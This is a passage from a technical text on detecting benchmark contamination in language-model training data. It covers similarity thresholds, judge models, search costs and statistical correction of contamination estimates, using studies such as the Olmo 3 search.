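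The similarities between different questions in a subject take little compute to measure and are a starting point for setting that subject's threshold. For example, if 99% of them were below 0.75 in algebra and below 0.45 in sociology, using those values as thresholds would give the two subjects roughly equal false-alarm rates. Both thresholds would still be too low for a corpus search, because a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 10,000 false alarms per question among a million unrelated passages. Some benchmarks also contain near-duplicates of their own items, which would raise the 99% point.

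### Calibrating on labelled pairs

A more reliable way to choose a threshold is to label a sample of pairs by hand and measure how precision changes with the score. Developers often train search models on MS MARCO and ORCAS, which together contain about 10.4 million queries, and test them on TREC topics. Fröbe and colleagues used this labeling method when counting how many of 275 test topics had near-duplicates among the training queries.

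They embedded the queries with a version of Sentence-BERT trained to detect paraphrases and retrieved the 100 nearest neighbours of each topic's title, description and alternative wordings. One person labelled a sample of 100 pairs with scores above 0.8. The lowest threshold with 90% precision on these labels was 0.91. It makes sense to choose the lowest threshold that meets the target because a higher one would flag fewer of the real duplicates.

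At a threshold of 0.91, the check flagged 3,960 queries as possible leaks for 181 of the 250 topics in Robust04, the largest test set. Two people then reviewed 827 candidates across all the test sets, taking up to five of the closest for each topic.

| Relation of the query to the topic's title | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Identical apart from word order or inflection | 187 |
| More specific (adds words) | 228 |
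| More general (drops words) | 124 |
| Reworded with some synonyms | 182 |
| Different topic | 106 |

The 721 candidates on the right topic make up 87% of the total, close to the 90% target. The reviewers read only the closest candidates, though, so precision may be lower among the rest. Precision drops to 72% if the more general queries don't count as leaks.

Reviewing the candidates changed the topic count much less. Of the 181 Robust04 topics the check flagged, 172 had at least one confirmed leak. A topic stays flagged as long as one of its candidates is real, so a count of contaminated items can be fairly accurate even if many individual matches are wrong.

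The labels were uncertain, since the two reviewers had an agreement score of only 0.59 on a trial set of 103 candidates. They settled their differences by discussion and then divided the other 724 candidates between them. The original sample was also small. If 50 of its 100 pairs scored above 0.91 and 45 of those were real, the 95% confidence interval for precision would be about 79% to 96%.

If a sample takes the same number of pairs from each score band, the precision estimate must also be weighted by band size. Suppose a threshold of 0.91 flags 3,000 pairs that score below 0.95, of which 80% are real matches, and 1,000 pairs that score above 0.95, all of them real. Without weighting, a sample of 20 pairs from each band would give an estimated precision of 90%, when the correct figure is 85%.

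### Duplicates below the sampled range

Fröbe and colleagues labelled no pairs below 0.8, so their sample can't show how many duplicates the check missed there. It could show what share of the real duplicates above 0.8 also exceeded 0.91, but not the recall for the whole collection.

Labelling random pairs from the lower range would hardly help. The 10.4 million queries and 275 topics form about 2.9 billion pairs, nearly all of them unrelated. If one pair in a million were a real duplicate that scored below 0.8, the check would miss about 2,900 duplicates, but a random sample of 100 pairs would almost certainly contain none.

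*Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* avoided this problem by sampling claims instead of pairs. Two people with expertise in journalism or fact-checking labelled 180 randomly chosen claims as contaminated or not, and the researchers then tried every threshold from 0 to 1. A random sample includes some items whose best match scores low, so it can reveal duplicates that a threshold misses, if the labellers have a way to find them. For a pretraining corpus, they would need to read more than the closest passage, because the real duplicate may rank lower.

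Accuracy is a poor target if one label is much more common than the other. If 75% of the items are clean, a check that never flags anything is 75% accurate. It is better to choose the threshold by the precision and recall the task requires.

Researchers can also plant known duplicates in the corpus and count how many the check finds. Spiesberger and colleagues generated duplicates of items from three benchmarks and compared them with the originals. In most cases, cosine similarity separated the duplicates from other pairs better than short n-grams and other measures of word overlap.

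Planting duplicates measures recall only for the kinds the researcher thinks to plant. When Spiesberger and colleagues classified 2,350 duplicates they had found in real training data, ordinary paraphrases in the same language made up 9.9% for CodeForces and 19.3% for MBPP. The largest group, 63.2% for CodeForces and 42.9% for MBPP, was problems that are stated differently but solved by the same algorithm. A threshold that finds every planted paraphrase may miss most of these.

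### The share of duplicates at each score

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how the share of real duplicates changes with the score, which is more informative than a single cut-off. They took pairs of programming tasks and training texts from the top 0.1% of scores, had a judge label all 128,408, and sorted them into 30 score bands. Below about 0.35, fewer than 1% of pairs were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7. The 60% to 85% range given earlier for scores above 0.8 is wide because few pairs scored that high.

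They suggest a practical threshold of 0.5 to 0.6, in the steep part of the curve. But the curve shows the share of pairs that are duplicates at a particular score, while a threshold's precision depends on all the pairs above it. Most of those pairs are usually just above the threshold, where the share is lowest. The next table shows the effect with invented numbers.

| Score band | Pairs | Real duplicates | Precision if the threshold is at the bottom of the band | Share of these duplicates found |
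|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 13% | 100% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 1,000 | 400 | 42% | 32% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 100 | 60 | 62% | 5% |
| 0.8 and over | 10 | 8 | 80% | 0.5% |

No threshold in this example works well without further review. At 0.5, seven of every eight flagged pairs are not duplicates. At 0.8, most flagged pairs are duplicates, but the check misses nearly all the duplicates in the data.

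The curve applies to one embedding model and two programming benchmarks. A curve for ZebraLogic, where most close matches were easier puzzles, would look different. The curve also depends on the broad definition of a semantic duplicate. If only close paraphrases counted, the share of duplicates would be lower at every score.

### Standard filters on confirmed duplicates

Spiesberger and colleagues then tested how many of their confirmed duplicates standard filters would have removed. They reproduced the methods described in several model reports and added some common alternatives. The table compares the results for the GPT-3, GPT-4 and UniXcoder methods, given in earlier sections, with the rest.

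| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: 50-character strings | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3: 13-word runs | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3: full pipeline | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full pipeline | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| Resemblance of at least 0.8, plus 13-gram containment | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Code-clone detection | – | 0.21% |
| UniXcoder: cosine of at least 0.8 | – | 0.20% |
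| All of these together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

No single filter removed more than about 6.5% of the pairs for either benchmark. The cosine filter did no better than string matching on MBPP.

String filters did better on CodeForces, probably because more of its duplicates were close to verbatim. In the classified sample, near-verbatim duplicates made up 15.3% of the CodeForces pairs and 2.2% of the MBPP pairs.

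These percentages are probably lower than they would be on unfiltered text, because the Olmo team had already filtered its data. That filtering was evidently incomplete, though, because rerunning Olmo 3's own pipeline still removed 5.83% of the CodeForces pairs. The team may not have applied the same settings to all the data or checked it against this benchmark.

### Why rare duplicates need a very low false-alarm rate

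Since duplicates are rare, precision depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus contains a million passages and 10 duplicates of one item. The check finds all 10, but wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other passages. That gives about 100 false alarms, so the precision is

10 / (10 + 100) ≈ 9%

The next table repeats the calculation for other false-alarm rates. The last column gives the probability that an item with no duplicates has at least one false match, assuming false alarms occur independently.

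| False-alarm rate | Expected false alarms per item | Precision for an item with 10 duplicates | Chance of flagging a clean item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 50% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 91% | 63% |
| 1 in 20 million | 0.05 | 99.5% | 5% |

The check flags an item on its single highest score, so it can have 91% precision for contaminated items and still falsely flag most clean ones. But false alarms tend to cluster on items with common wording, so the share of clean items flagged would probably be lower than 63%.

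Fröbe and colleagues needed a false-alarm rate this low. Their 3,960 candidates for Robust04 came from about 2.6 billion query-topic pairs. If a tenth of the candidates were wrong, the rate was roughly one in 6.5 million.

At the same threshold, a corpus with 100 times as many unrelated passages produces 100 times as many false alarms per benchmark item. A threshold calibrated on a 1% sample of a corpus may therefore be too low for the full corpus.

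A small test can't measure very low false-alarm rates. If a check raises no false alarms on 100 unrelated pairs, the researcher can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 20 million, the check would have to raise no false alarms on about 60 million unrelated pairs.

A practical alternative is to write new questions after corpus collection ends and run them through the same search. The new questions must match the benchmark in length, subject and style, or their scores won't be comparable. Nearly every flag on these questions is a false alarm, so if the threshold flags 10 of 200, it would probably flag about 5% of the clean benchmark items too.

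As a different control, Wang and colleagues ran the same check on xLam, another dataset for training models to use tools. At 0.9, the check flagged 5.25% of tools for the benchmark with xLam and 2.92% with their own dataset. This suggests that their dataset overlaps less with the benchmark, but it doesn't show how many of the matches in either dataset are real. For a second benchmark, API-Bank, the figures were 1.887% and 3.774%. These are consistent with one and two flagged tools out of 53, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

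The precision needed depends on how the flagged passages will be used. A developer cleaning training data may accept a threshold with 9% precision, since deleting 100 unrelated passages out of a million barely changes the data. The same threshold would be useless for reporting how many benchmark items are contaminated, because it would flag every item.

### Fixed values, top-k and percentiles

Some researchers take the k highest-scoring passages for each item, or those in a top percentile, instead of setting a fixed threshold. These rules need no calibration when the embedding model changes, because they use only the order of the scores. But they return passages whether or not any duplicates exist, so measuring contamination requires a further check on each pair.

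| Rule | If the item has no duplicates | If the corpus doubles in size |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | May flag nothing | About twice as many false alarms |
| Top k | Still returns k passages | Still returns k, so a loose duplicate may drop out |
| Top percentile | Still returns the same share of passages | Returns twice as many |

In some of their searches with a language-model judge, Yang and colleagues set k to 1. This requires only one judgement per item, but it can miss many duplicates because the judge sees only the closest match. In Spiesberger and colleagues' search, the closest match was a duplicate for 28% of CodeForces problems, while about 76% had at least one duplicate among the 100 closest matches from each training dataset.

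A small k also limits how well the rule can clean a corpus. If a benchmark question occurs 500 times in the training data and the search returns only 20 matches, at least 480 copies remain unless the developer removes those matches and searches again.

With a percentile rule, the number of pairs to read grows with the size of the dataset. Spiesberger and colleagues used the top 0.1% of scores in each of five datasets. This gave 169 candidates per item in the smallest dataset, which has about 169,000 prompts, and 2,000 in one with two million prompts. Because 2,000 is far too many to read for every item, they judged either the top 100 or a random 100. The top 100 are better for finding duplicates, while a random 100 show how common duplicates are across the whole range.

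A fixed threshold and a top-k rule can work together. For each benchmark question, the Nemotron check selects the 20 candidates with the highest combined score for wording and meaning, plus the top two on each measure alone. It then sends only those that reach the cosine or n-gram threshold to the judge. The top-k rule limits the number of judgements for questions with many similar passages, and the threshold avoids judgements on questions with no close match.

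When the dataset is small enough, researchers can read the closest matches. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 12 groups of benchmarks. The highest tf-idf cosine was 0.083, so none of the thresholds in the first table would have flagged anything. The researchers still selected 190 pairs by short shared phrases and word similarity, and a review of their meaning found no contamination. Both selection methods relied on shared wording, so they might have missed a completely reworded task.

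*Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for the later stages of training, selected pairs by embedding similarity instead. For the mathematics and knowledge benchmarks most prone to leakage, an exhaustive search for shared runs of eight words found 26 contaminated pairs. The researchers then read every training sample with a high cosine similarity to a benchmark problem and confirmed another 42. Most of the 68 pairs were verbatim or lightly reformatted problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, so the embeddings helped find even duplicates with little or no rewording.

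## Searching a pretraining corpus and confirming the matches

A threshold applies only to text that has been embedded and compared with the benchmark items. When a corpus has trillions of tokens, researchers usually embed only a small sample, and the closest matches still need a second check before they count as contamination.

### Preparing the passages and the items

Prompts in post-training data are already separate texts, but web pages and code files have to be split into passages. It helps to split them where the content changes, such as between numbered questions on an exam page or functions in a source file. Each passage should be stored with a record of its document and position, because the answer to a question may be in the next passage.

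Searching whole documents can miss matches. Yang and colleagues searched for HumanEval tasks in a 4 GB subset of The Stack, a collection of openly licensed source code. The subset's 500,000 or so entries average roughly 8 kilobytes, so most are probably whole files, many times longer than a HumanEval task. An embedding model limited to 512 tokens would read only about the first quarter of such a file.

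The researcher also has to decide whether to compare the question alone or with its answer. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, studied n-gram overlap on 13 benchmarks and joined the correct option to the question for the multiple-choice ones. Adding the wrong options often doesn't help find matches. For example, Yang and colleagues found a match in FLAN, a fine-tuning collection, for an MMLU item that asks what type of meat is on a traditional Reuben sandwich. The matching text describes the sandwich, asks nearly the same question and mentions the right answer, corned beef, but none of the wrong options, which are turkey, bologna and pepperoni.

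Adding the answer to the question helps find passages that state the fact without asking the question, but it can lower the score of a page that has only the question. There is little need to choose between the two versions, because comparing each passage with both takes almost no extra compute when a benchmark has few items and the passages need embedding only once.

If the corpus is too large to embed, the researcher has to take a sample with the same mix of sources. Spiesberger and colleagues used stratified reservoir sampling for Olmo 3's pretraining data. In its basic form, reservoir sampling fills a list with the first n texts from a source. It then accepts the i-th text with probability n/i, and each accepted text replaces a random one on the list. Every text has the same chance of selection, and the program doesn't have to hold the whole source in memory. The stratified version does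 this separately for each part of the corpus.

### What the search costs

Comparing vectors takes most of the computation when they are word counts, but with a large embedding model, making the vectors takes far more. The model in the Olmo 3 search has 8 billion parameters and needs about 16 billion operations per token, or about 3 trillion for an average passage of 185 tokens. Comparing the finished vector with all 257 MBPP tasks takes about 2 million operations if each vector has 4,096 numbers. Embedding the passage therefore takes more than a million times as much computation as checking it against the benchmark.

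Yang and colleagues give the complexity of an embedding search as O(MN + M + N), for M training texts and N test items, compared with O(MN) for n-gram overlap. The extra M term matters because it represents running a neural network on every training text.

N-gram searches can take even less compute than the formula suggests. For *K2-Horizon*, the developers indexed the 8-grams in the benchmark items and looked for matches in each training document. A lookup takes about the same time whether the index covers one benchmark or twenty, so they could scan all their training data.

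IronLLM is a small language model for robots and cars, and its developers used a different method for each kind of data. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *IronLLM*, describe an n-gram check on the pretraining corpus and an embedding check on the fine-tuning data only. The n-gram check gives each candidate pair the score

0.75 × question overlap + 0.25 × answer overlap

The question overlap gives more weight to rare 5-grams. The check flags a pair if the score reaches 0.8 or the answer overlap alone reaches 0.5. A verbatim question without its answer scores 0.75, so it isn't flagged automatically, but borderline cases go through benchmark-specific rules and manual inspection. For the fine-tuning data, a judge and then a person reviewed pairs with a cosine above 0.8.

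The paper doesn't explain this split, but computing time is a likely reason. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded about 260 GB of text (roughly 65 billion tokens) in about two days on eight H100 GPUs. At that rate, the 6.2 trillion tokens of IronLLM's pretraining run would take about 190 days on the same GPUs, while a billion tokens of fine-tuning instructions would take less than an hour. An embedding model with 0.6 billion parameters needs about a thirteenth of the computation, which would cut the time for the pretraining data to about two weeks. Most developers can afford two weeks on eight GPUs, so computing time is a weak excuse for the habit of skipping this check.

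### Approximate search

Exact search compares each item with every passage. For a single benchmark, a program can do this as it embeds the corpus, keeping each item's 100 best matches and discarding the other vectors. Keeping all the vectors lets the program check later benchmarks without embedding the corpus again, but at two bytes per number, 350 million vectors of 4,096 numbers fill about 2.9 terabytes, eleven times as much space as the text.

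Approximate search makes repeated searches faster by skipping most of the comparisons. One common method sorts the vectors into groups around central points. With 20,000 groups, the program compares the item with each group's centre and then searches only the 200 nearest groups, which takes about 3.5 million comparisons instead of 350 million.

The search misses any duplicate in a group it skips. It will find an exact copy of the item, which has the same vector and therefore the same nearest centre. But a paraphrase with a cosine of 0.8 is at an angle of 37 degrees to the item and can easily belong to another group. The search is therefore most likely to miss the loose duplicates that embeddings are supposed to find.

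Another method links each vector to some of its neighbours. The search follows these links towards the item, but it can stop at a passage that is closer to the item than its linked neighbours without being the closest overall. Many systems also compress the vectors. At 64 bytes each, all 350 million would take about 22 GB, which fits in the memory of one large GPU. Compression changes the scores slightly, so the program should recompute the cosines of the best candidates from the full vectors before applying a threshold.

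To measure how many matches an approximate search misses, a researcher can run an exact search for a few dozen items and count how many of their true nearest neighbours the approximate search also returned. If it returned 95%, an item with one duplicate would have about a 5% chance of being missed, while an item with ten would almost certainly still have a match. The loss may be larger for harder cases, because the 95% includes easy ones such as exact copies. Spiesberger and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing each item with every passage they had embedded.

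### Cosine to search, a judge to decide

Cosine similarity is better for ranking passages than for deciding which are duplicates. In 2023, Yang and colleagues proposed using it only for the ranking. For each test item, their method finds the k training texts with the highest cosine similarity, then uses GPT-4 to check whether each one is a rewording of the item. Pairing HumanEval's 164 tasks with 500,000 entries from The Stack gives 82 million pairs, but with k set to 1, GPT-4 checks only 164 of them.

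The judge raised no false alarms when tested on the same kinds of pairs as the embedding models. Its F1 scores imply that it recognised about 92 of 100 reworded questions in algebra, 89 in sociology and 94 in US history. It therefore missed more duplicates than the English-centred embedding model in algebra and sociology, but far fewer in history. It also recognised 99 of 100 programs rewritten in Python, 95 translated into C and 96 translated into JavaScript. The test used ready-made pairs, so it doesn't measure how many duplicates the cosine ranking would have failed to pass to the judge.

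Yang and colleagues then applied the method to real training data. The first three rows of the table are samples of pretraining datasets.

| Training data | Texts searched | Benchmark | Items with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack, 4 GB subset | 500,000 | HumanEval | 31 of 164 (18.9%) |
| StarCoder-Data, 2.4 GB subset | 500,000 | HumanEval | 26 of 164 (15.9%) |
| RedPajama, 16 GB of its GitHub data | 1,625,000 | HumanEval | 14 of 164 (8.5%) |
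| CodeAlpaca | 20,000 | HumanEval | 21 of 164 (12.8%) |
| MathInstruct | 262,000 | MATH | 769 of 5,000 (15.4%) |
| FLAN, step-by-step reasoning part | 184,000 | MMLU | 76 of 14,042 (0.5%) |

The full pretraining datasets presumably contain matches for more items than these samples do. Matches can also appear without anyone copying a benchmark. For example, an OpenAI model wrote CodeAlpaca's 20,000 examples, and one asks for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n, which is also a HumanEval task.

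Even in this study, a "rephrased" program could handle more bases than the original. One HumanEval task is to convert a number to a base below 10. The matching program in RedPajama uses letters as well as digits, and works for bases up to 16.

Some later checks use two thresholds to reduce the number of pairs the judge must examine. *TRACER* (2026), a method for finding contamination in the post-training data of code models, started with more than two million pairs. It drops pairs below the lower threshold, counts those at or above the upper one as exact duplicates, and examines only the pairs in between more closely. The upper threshold is risky for benchmarks in which a changed number or an added "not" changes the answer, because pairs that differ only in this way can score almost 1.

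### How much the judge helps

Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, measured the benefit on 16 mathematics datasets for reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards a model for correct answers. Xin compared the datasets' roughly 1.67 million items with 1,949 questions from six benchmarks. Two reviewers labelled 594 candidate pairs without seeing the scores or each other's labels. The table gives results for the 146 pairs Xin set aside for the final test, weighted to represent all the candidates. Each cosine rule also removes everything the word-overlap rule removes.

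| Rule for removing an item | Precision | Recall among candidates | Items removed from all 16 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 100% | 7% | 82 |
| Exact match or high word overlap | 70% | 30% | 1,021 |
| Cosine of at least 0.98 | 70% | 30% | 1,106 |
| Cosine of at least 0.95 | 82% | 63% | 1,491 |
| Cosine of at least 0.90 | 67% | 88% | 2,720 |
| Cosine of at least 0.80 | 16% | 99% | 16,067 |
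| Judge, with fixed rules for pairs it hadn't read | 98% | 98% | 1,314 |

No cosine threshold reached 90% on both measures. On the other 448 pairs, no threshold had a precision above 22%, while the judge's was 95%. In a separate sample of 80 training items, the 0.80 threshold removed 59, and reviewers found that 52 of these matched no benchmark question. The judge-based rule removed six, none of them clearly by mistake.

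The definition of contamination accounts for part of the gap. Xin doesn't count a problem with changed numbers as contamination, but such problems are common in mathematics datasets and score high. Some pairs were too unclear for the reviewers to label. If all of those count as errors, the judge's precision drops to 94% on the final test and 81% on the other pairs.

The recall figures cover only pairs that an earlier search had selected as candidates. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) show in *BenchMarker* how much a search can miss, though they had no corpus and searched the web instead. Their tool sends a multiple-choice question and its correct answer to a search engine, then asks a judge whether the item appears in the results. People searched for the same 229 items by hand. With Google and GPT-5, the best combination, precision was 86%, but the reported F1 of 0.68 implies a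 recall of about 56%.

Changing the judge made little difference. Accuracy with Google's results was between 69% and 71% for all three models, but with GPT-5 as the judge it ranged from 54% to 71% depending on the search service. Balepur and colleagues found that Google's API returned only some of the pages its public site did, so many of the copies that people had found were never passed to the judge.

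### The search of Olmo 3's data

Spiesberger and colleagues applied the two-stage approach to a larger body of text than earlier studies had. Their 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data left out its long-context documents. The datasets from the three later stages, which they searched in full, came to only about 4 GB of the 260 GB, so nearly all the text was from pretraining. (The paper gives the size of the main pretraining mix as 6.0 TB, but 1% of that would be only 60 GB. The name of the dataset suggests 6 trillion tokens, or about 24 TB, which fits the total.)

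They kept passages of 50 to 2,048 tokens. A forum post containing only the nine-word MATH question about multiples of 11 would be too short for the search to find. The minimum length also matters for MBPP, since many of its questions are a single line. In a 2,048-token passage, a one-line question makes up so little of the text that the rest would dilute the similarity score.

The judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, compared each programming task with 100 candidates from each of the five datasets, either the 100 closest or 100 chosen at random. For MBPP, each selection method required about 128,500 comparisons. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, then rechecked the pairs that Flash had flagged.

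The search found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP task and for 75.9% of the 468 CodeForces problems. If only the closest match is counted, the CodeForces figure is much lower and the MBPP figure is slightly lower.

| Matches read per item | MBPP tasks with a duplicate | CodeForces problems with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Closest match only | 90% | 28% |
| 100 closest in each dataset | 100% | 76% |

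Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a duplicate.

These rates include more than ordinary paraphrases, which were a minority for both benchmarks. The definition also covers harder tasks that contain the item, which made up 22.6% of the classified MBPP duplicates and 8.0% of those for CodeForces. For example, one MBPP task is to check whether two lists share an element, and its match is to list all the shared elements. Another 7.9% of the MBPP duplicates were in a different programming language.

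A match also doesn't guarantee that the training text has the right answer. For an MBPP task on the volume of a sphere, the search found a short C-style function in the pretraining data that multiplies by (4/3). In C, dividing one whole number by another drops the remainder, so 4/3 is 1 and the function returns three quarters of the correct volume. The pipeline labelled the pair equivalent because its instructions were to compare the tasks and ignore the solutions.

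Under the paper's definition, a duplicate must be enough to solve the test item. The instructions for CodeForces were looser, and the final judge had to accept a pair if the training problem gave "significant algorithmic insight" for "a major part" of the test problem. Some of the CodeForces duplicates may therefore help with an item without being enough to solve it.

### How far to trust the judge

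Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand to check the first judge. The table shows how often the judge classified each kind of pair as a duplicate.

| Label given by a person | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Same task in other words (a duplicate) | 100% | 96.5% |
| Training task contains the item (a duplicate) | 69.6% | 83.5% |
| Training task covers only part of the item | 4.3% | 5.5% |
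| Related | 0% | – |
| Unrelated | 0% | 4.5% |

Because the judge missed duplicates more often than it reported false ones, the paper concludes that its prevalence figures are lower bounds. That doesn't follow for the share of items with at least one duplicate, because one false positive among hundreds of checked pairs is enough to flag an item. If the judge wrongly accepted 4.5% of unrelated pairs and its errors were independent, it would flag 99% of clean items after checking 100 pairs for each.

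False alarms are unlikely to explain the MBPP result. About 40% of the pairs from the top 0.1% were duplicates, far above the 4.5% error rate, and the closest match was a duplicate for 90% of tasks. The error rate is also very uncertain because it comes from 20 pairs that the judge labelled ten times each, so one pair misjudged nine times would be enough to produce it.

The CodeForces figure depends more on the judge. The search confirmed 1,150 pairs. If the judge read 100 matches from each of the five datasets for all 468 problems, it read 234,000 pairs, and about 0.5% were confirmed. A false-alarm rate of 0.5% could produce that many confirmations by itself, and the hand-labelled sample is far too small to rule out such a rate. The second model should have removed many of the false alarms, but the 28% for the closest match is safer because each problem has few chances of a false alarm.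 If the judge is reliable, the 76% is closer to what a thorough search would find.

Human reviewers also disagree sometimes. Xin's two reviewers chose the same label for 89.4% of the 594 pairs, and a third review settled the other 63. The two reviewers had six labels, so some disagreements were probably about the kind of match rather than whether it was contamination. Human review is still the only independent check on a judge, but reviewing 234,000 pairs at one minute each would take 3,900 hours.

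A small trained classifier can also cut the cost. Spiesberger and colleagues trained one model for each benchmark on about 13,000 pairs that the judge had labelled. The MBPP classifier found 125 of 140 duplicates in a test set and wrongly flagged three of the 420 other pairs. Its precision of 98% and recall of 89% are slightly better than those of the CodeForces classifier described earlier.

The labels in these tests came from the judge, so the scores measure agreement with the judge, not with people. A classifier trained on them will tend to repeat the judge's mistakes, including its failure to catch harder problems that contain the item. Three false alarms in 420 is a rate of 0.7%, which would flag about half of all clean items after 100 checks per item. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest using such a model instead of a cosine threshold to filter training data, where a few false alarms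 matter little.

### The ZebraLogic puzzles

The clearest matches were the copies of ZebraLogic puzzles that Spiesberger and colleagues found, which needed no judge to confirm them. The copies included the solutions and were in the dataset for reinforcement learning, the last training stage of Olmo 3 Instruct. They covered about half of the 1,000 puzzles, but 70% or more of those with a grid of four by four or larger.

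Any string search that compared this dataset with ZebraLogic would have found these matches, so the Olmo team's filtering must have left out either this dataset or this benchmark, even though the team reported a ZebraLogic score.

The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 18% to 28.4% during the stage before reinforcement learning, and then to 32.9% during reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues found no ZebraLogic duplicates in the data for the earlier stage, so they attribute the first gain to better reasoning and say the second probably came from training on the test puzzles. The copies make that plausible, but the timing is weak evidence, because the larger gain came without any known copies and reinforcement learning on other problems could also have raised the score by 4.5 points. A better test would compare the gains on copied and uncopied puzzles of the same size, since the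 copies were concentrated among the larger grids.

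## From flagged items to an estimate of contamination

After confirming the matches, the researcher can estimate contamination from the list of flagged items by correcting for the check's errors and for the text it never searched. Determining whether the matches raised the model's score requires separate evidence.

### Three quantities that reports confuse

A contamination figure can describe the benchmark, the training data or the model's score. The 12.8% that Yang and colleagues report for CodeAlpaca is a share of HumanEval. Their wording, "has a significant portion (12.8%) of rephrased samples from HumanEval", makes it sound like a share of CodeAlpaca.

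| Quantity | HumanEval and CodeAlpaca |
|---|---|
| Share of items with a match | 21 of 164, or 12.8% |
| Share of training passages that match | Roughly 21 of 20,000, or 0.1% |
| Points added to the score | Unknown without testing a model |

The share of documents flagged can be small even when most benchmark items have leaked. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports that in the worst case 5,991 of 10,546,863 generated documents (0.057%) shared a 10-gram with a benchmark item, and calls this negligible. But 5,991 documents are enough to match every item in a 1,000-item benchmark nearly six times. The share of documents is still a sensible way to compare corpora, which was the purpose of that audit.

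To estimate the points added, Singh and colleagues subtract the score on the unflagged items from the score on the whole benchmark. This is the same as

gain = flagged share × (accuracy on flagged items − accuracy on unflagged items)

The model in the earlier example scored 80% overall but 71.4% on the items it hadn't seen, so the estimated gain is 8.6 points.

Many of a benchmark's items can be flagged without a meaningful gain in models' scores. Singh and colleagues' string-matching rules flagged up to about half of the items in COPA and SIQA, two tests of everyday reasoning, but none of the seven models had a meaningful gain. For Llama 1 65B, an early model from Meta, the estimated gain was 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on Big Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

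These estimates, like the earlier comparisons of word-count similarity with accuracy, are only correlations, because the flagged items may be easier. Singh and colleagues chose each threshold to maximise the gain relative to its standard error, which favours thresholds that look good by chance. The method also needs a clean subset for comparison, and MBPP has none if Olmo 3's data really contains a duplicate of every task.

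### Correcting for the check's errors

Sensitivity is the check's recall, counted in contaminated items. Specificity is the share of clean items that it leaves unflagged. If π is the true share of contaminated items, the check flags

flagged share = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

The first term is the true matches and the second is the false alarms. Solving for π gives

π = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

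Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges. Suppose a check flags 200 of 1,000 items, with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.95. Then π = 0.15 / 0.55, or 27%, so about 273 items are contaminated. The check flags 164 of them and 36 of the 727 clean ones.

The correction also adds uncertainty. Suppose the researcher measured sensitivity on 50 contaminated items and specificity on 200 clean ones. The 95% interval for π is then roughly 18% to 36%, and more than half of the variance comes from the small sample of contaminated items. An interval that ignored the check's errors would run from 17.5% to 22.5% and exclude the corrected estimate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for calculating such intervals and for dividing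 the labelling effort between the two groups.

A weak check makes the estimate much less stable because the denominator is small, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. In the example, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share moves the estimate by 1.8 points. If the sensitivity were 0.2, the same error would move the estimate by 6.7 points.

As with pairs, false alarms matter most when contamination is rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about content moderation. If only 1% of items are contaminated, the check in the example flags 5.6% of the benchmark. Raising its sensitivity to 0.8 would barely change the flagged share, while halving its false alarms would reduce that share to 3.1%.

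The formula gives a negative estimate if the flagged share is lower than the false-alarm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to estimate how often different reviewers make similar comments, sets such results to zero. For a contamination check, that zero would mean only that false alarms could account for all the flags.

A check that flags nothing may be failing to detect the kind of duplicate in the corpus. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that reported no defects in a batch of AI agents' conversations that contained some, and notes that reweighting cannot recover the true defect rate from zero flags.

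### Error rates for items and for pairs

The formula takes error rates for whole items, but most researchers measure them on pairs of an item and a passage, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts one unrelated pair in 2,000, finds 60% of duplicate pairs, and reads 100 passages per item. Its specificity is 0.9995 for pairs but only about 0.95 for items. If each contaminated item has three duplicates among the passages, the judge's sensitivity for items is 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 0.94. If the judge flags 20% of items, the formula gives an estimate of 33% contamination with the pair rates and 17% with the item rates.

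The new questions and planted duplicates described earlier can supply the specificity and sensitivity for items.

Error rates also differ between items, especially between short and long ones. In the next table, which again uses invented numbers, half of the 1,000 items are short and half are long. The labelled sample has equal numbers of each, so the average error rates are the same as before.

| Items | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged | Corrected |
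|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.80 | 0.90 | 24% | 20% |
| Long | 0.40 | 1.00 | 16% | 40% |
| All, using average error rates | 0.60 | 0.95 | 20% | 27% |
| All, corrected separately and combined | – | – | 20% | 30% |

The long items have twice the true contamination rate of the short ones, even though the short ones look more contaminated. The overall estimate changes by only three points, so a researcher who checked only that estimate would miss the reversal.

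### Correcting for sampling

If a search covers a randomly chosen fraction r of the corpus, the probability that the sample contains at least one of an item's k copies is 1 − (1 − r)^k. For a 1% sample, this probability is 1% for an item with one copy, about 10% for an item with 10 copies, and about 63% for an item with 100 copies.

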